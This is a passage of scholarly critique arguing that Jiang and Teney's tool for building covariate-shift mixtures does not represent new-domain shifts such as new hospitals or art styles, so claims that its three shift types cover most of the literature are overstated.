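The evidence doesn't support even the claim that the three types cover most of the literature if "covariate shift" means only that some attribute values become more or less common, which is the only kind that Jiang and Teney's tool builds. New domains are the largest category in the language review, and four of the seven datasets in the comparison by Ye and colleagues involve new hospitals, places or styles. The wide meaning of "covariate shift" therefore can't be used to argue that tests on the tool's mixtures are representative, since a method could do well on every mixture of forest and lake photographs and still fail on paintings.

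Jiang and Teney acknowledge this gap. Their caveat about other forms of covariate shift fairly describes what their tool can do, so it would be unreasonable to read them as claiming that their mixtures reproduce every kind of shift. But the forms they set aside are among the most heavily studied, so the caveat excludes more than "most, if not all" suggests. Their preprint had called the three types the major ones, and the surveys and benchmarks support that wording better.
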